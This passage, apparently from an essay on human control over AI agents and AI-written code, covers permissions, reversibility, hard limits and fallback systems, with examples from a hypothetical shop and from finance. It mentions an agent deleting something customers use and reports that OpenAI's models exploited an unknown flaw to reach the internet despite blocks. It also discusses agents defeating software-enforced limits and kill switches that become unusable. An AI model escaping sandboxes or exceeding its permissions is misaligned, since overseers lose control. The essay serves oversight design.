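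What Amazon changed is uncertain. Fortune reports Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Other reports say the rule covers junior and mid-level engineers. But according to Tech Brew, an Amazon spokesperson disputed the account of a new review process.

Both explanations of the December outage could be true. If an agent deletes something that customers use, it has made a bad choice, and somebody has also given it permission to delete that thing. Calling this a human error is reasonable if the company then looks at who set the permission and why, but much less reasonable if it merely tells engineers to be more careful.

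An extra signature helps if the senior engineer knows something the junior one doesn't, such as which other systems depend on the code. It also takes time from the people who know the most and have the least time to spare. Brunnermeier describes the same difficulty in finance. If AI traders need human approval too rarely, they act unchecked when it matters most, and if they need it too often, people approve everything. He adds that when the approver can't understand the action, requiring approval makes someone liable again but doesn't restore control.

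### Five powers of control

To control a system, people must be able to notice a fault, stop the system, undo what it did, repair it and replace it. An organisation can have some of these abilities without the others, and they require different kinds of knowledge.

| Power | What people have to understand | What remains if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What a correct result looks like from outside | Complaints from the people it harmed |
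| Stop | How to switch it off, and what depends on it | A switch with unknown side effects |
| Undo | Everything the change affected | The old code, with the harm still in place |
| Repair | Why the fault happens and what a fix might break | Trial and error, usually by an agent |
| Replace | Everything the system is supposed to do | Dependence on the system and its supplier |

People may be able to notice a fault without knowing the code. If the shop takes 200 orders an hour, it should make 200 charges an hour, and the finance team can compare the two numbers. But somebody has to choose the right thing to measure, and nobody at the shop was checking how old the gift-card balances were. People who rely on AI-written legal advice or research often have nothing so simple to measure, so they need to understand more of the subject to notice a fault.

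Anyone can use a clearly marked switch to stop the system, but deciding whether to use it requires knowing what stopping will do. If the engineer turns off the payment code, the shop stops selling, and the money for a half-completed refund may have left the shop's bank account without appearing in its records. Unless she knows about such cases, she can't tell whether stopping will do more harm than waiting an hour.

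Suppose a fault charges 3% of customers twice and nobody notices for six hours, by which time it has affected 36 of 1,200 orders. The engineer can restore the old code in five minutes, but this doesn't return anyone's money. To refund them, she needs a list of the 36 customers, which exists only if someone decided in advance to record every charge. In other fields, the harm may be impossible to undo. Retracting an AI-written paper, for instance, doesn't undo the treatment that a doctor chose after reading it.

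Repair takes the most knowledge of the code itself, roughly what Naur meant by having the theory of a program. Some of the teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed leave repairs to an AI system. This may work well for years, but the teams can fix only what the system can fix, and they have little protection against a fix that causes a new fault the tests don't cover.

A team can replace code it has never understood if it has kept the reasons and goals behind the code and can get its data out of the old system. Without either those reasons or an understanding of the code, the team has to keep the system, even if it can switch it off briefly.

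### Designs that need less understanding

Designers can reduce what people need to know about a system instead of teaching them more about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. The authorities could remove the problem by giving such cars separate lanes. A software team can do something similar by limiting what an agent or its code can affect.

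The most direct way is to limit the agent's permissions. If the agent can change the payment code but can't delete customer records, the engineer doesn't have to read its work to know that the records are safe from deletion. Limited permissions also make the tracing condition easier to meet, because she has fewer possible effects to understand. They don't help with tracking, because code that can only make charges can still make the wrong charges.

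*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that what an AI system can do in the world depends on its access and permissions at least as much as on its intelligence. It therefore recommends that governments and companies give agents only the permissions they need, separate the people who approve sensitive actions, enforce delays and keep critical knowledge out of reach.

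Luuk supports the argument with a simulation in which agents search for improvements by testing one idea after another. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes the same time for every agent. In the fast, digital version, a very intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as quickly as an ordinary one. When ten of the 100 possible improvements also needed a slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as quickly.

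The result is mostly arithmetic. If one agent needs 10 hours and another needs 86, adding 32 hours of waiting to each brings the totals to 42 and 118, also a ratio of 2.8. The simulation shows that delays take away much of a fast agent's lead. It doesn't show that anyone would use the delay to discover a bad plan, and Luuk says it is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

Luuk also concedes that these limits are weakest where everything happens inside computers, as in machine-speed financial transfers. Luuk proposes requiring something physical there, such as a key or a second person. The shop could require someone to confirm any refund above £500 on a separate device. Luuk accepts that such limits will fail if every complex system has a flaw that a clever enough agent will find, and that people would then have to rely on the agent's own goals being sound. Luuk doubts that complex systems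 generally have such flaws. But software flaws can defeat the limits that software enforces. In the Hugging Face incident, as Brunnermeier notes, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, although their developers had meant to block direct access.

Restrictions make agents less useful, which is why Luuk expects companies to resist them. Limiting what agents know can also reduce shared understanding. In the shop, an agent that can't see the finance team's records is less likely to leak them, but it also can't find out about the Friday refunds and warn the engineer that the team will have to stop making those refunds.

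The shop could make the change easier to undo by sending 5% of its orders through the new code for the first day, keeping the old version ready and recording every charge. At the earlier rate of 3%, six hours of the fault would then produce about two double charges instead of 36. But the release would be slower, and the shop would have more records to protect. A small trial can also miss a rare fault, and it wouldn't show how the code handles a database failure unless one happened that day.

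A simple hard limit can work even if nobody knows why the code is failing. The payment system could block any refund larger than the original payment and pause when charges exceed orders by five. With six double charges an hour, it would pause after about 50 minutes. The first rule would also stop a manager from adding £10 to an angry customer's full refund as an apology. Brunnermeier defends such blunt rules for finance because a clever trader can find more ways around a complicated one, but he admits they restrict good and bad risks alike.

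He also doubts that people can count on a kill switch. Automated traders supply most of the liquidity in financial markets, meaning they are usually ready to buy when others sell. Switching them off suddenly would remove that liquidity, leave other firms' protective trades half finished and trigger demands for cash. Once a market depends on AI traders, the authorities may be unable to switch them off without doing too much harm.

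Brunnermeier therefore wants a fallback that people can run. He proposes separate markets, one for fast trading by AI systems and one for slow, simple orders. If the fast market fails, people can move essential trades to the slow one, which makes the threat to switch off the fast one more believable. He compares the slow market to cash, which still worked when a blackout in Spain and Portugal stopped card payments in April 2025. However, two smaller markets are less efficient than one large one when nothing goes wrong.

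A fallback works only if people keep using it. Otherwise, the equipment decays and, as Bainbridge observed of operators, the skills fade. Brunnermeier expects the slow market to preserve human expertise, but traders may abandon that market if the fast one gives them better prices. Somebody would then have to pay to keep it open.

The shop could keep its old payment code running for 5% of orders, or about 240 a day, though it would then have to maintain two systems. The old code still charges some customers twice when their connection drops, but everyone knows about that fault, and the finance team knows how to refund those customers every Friday.
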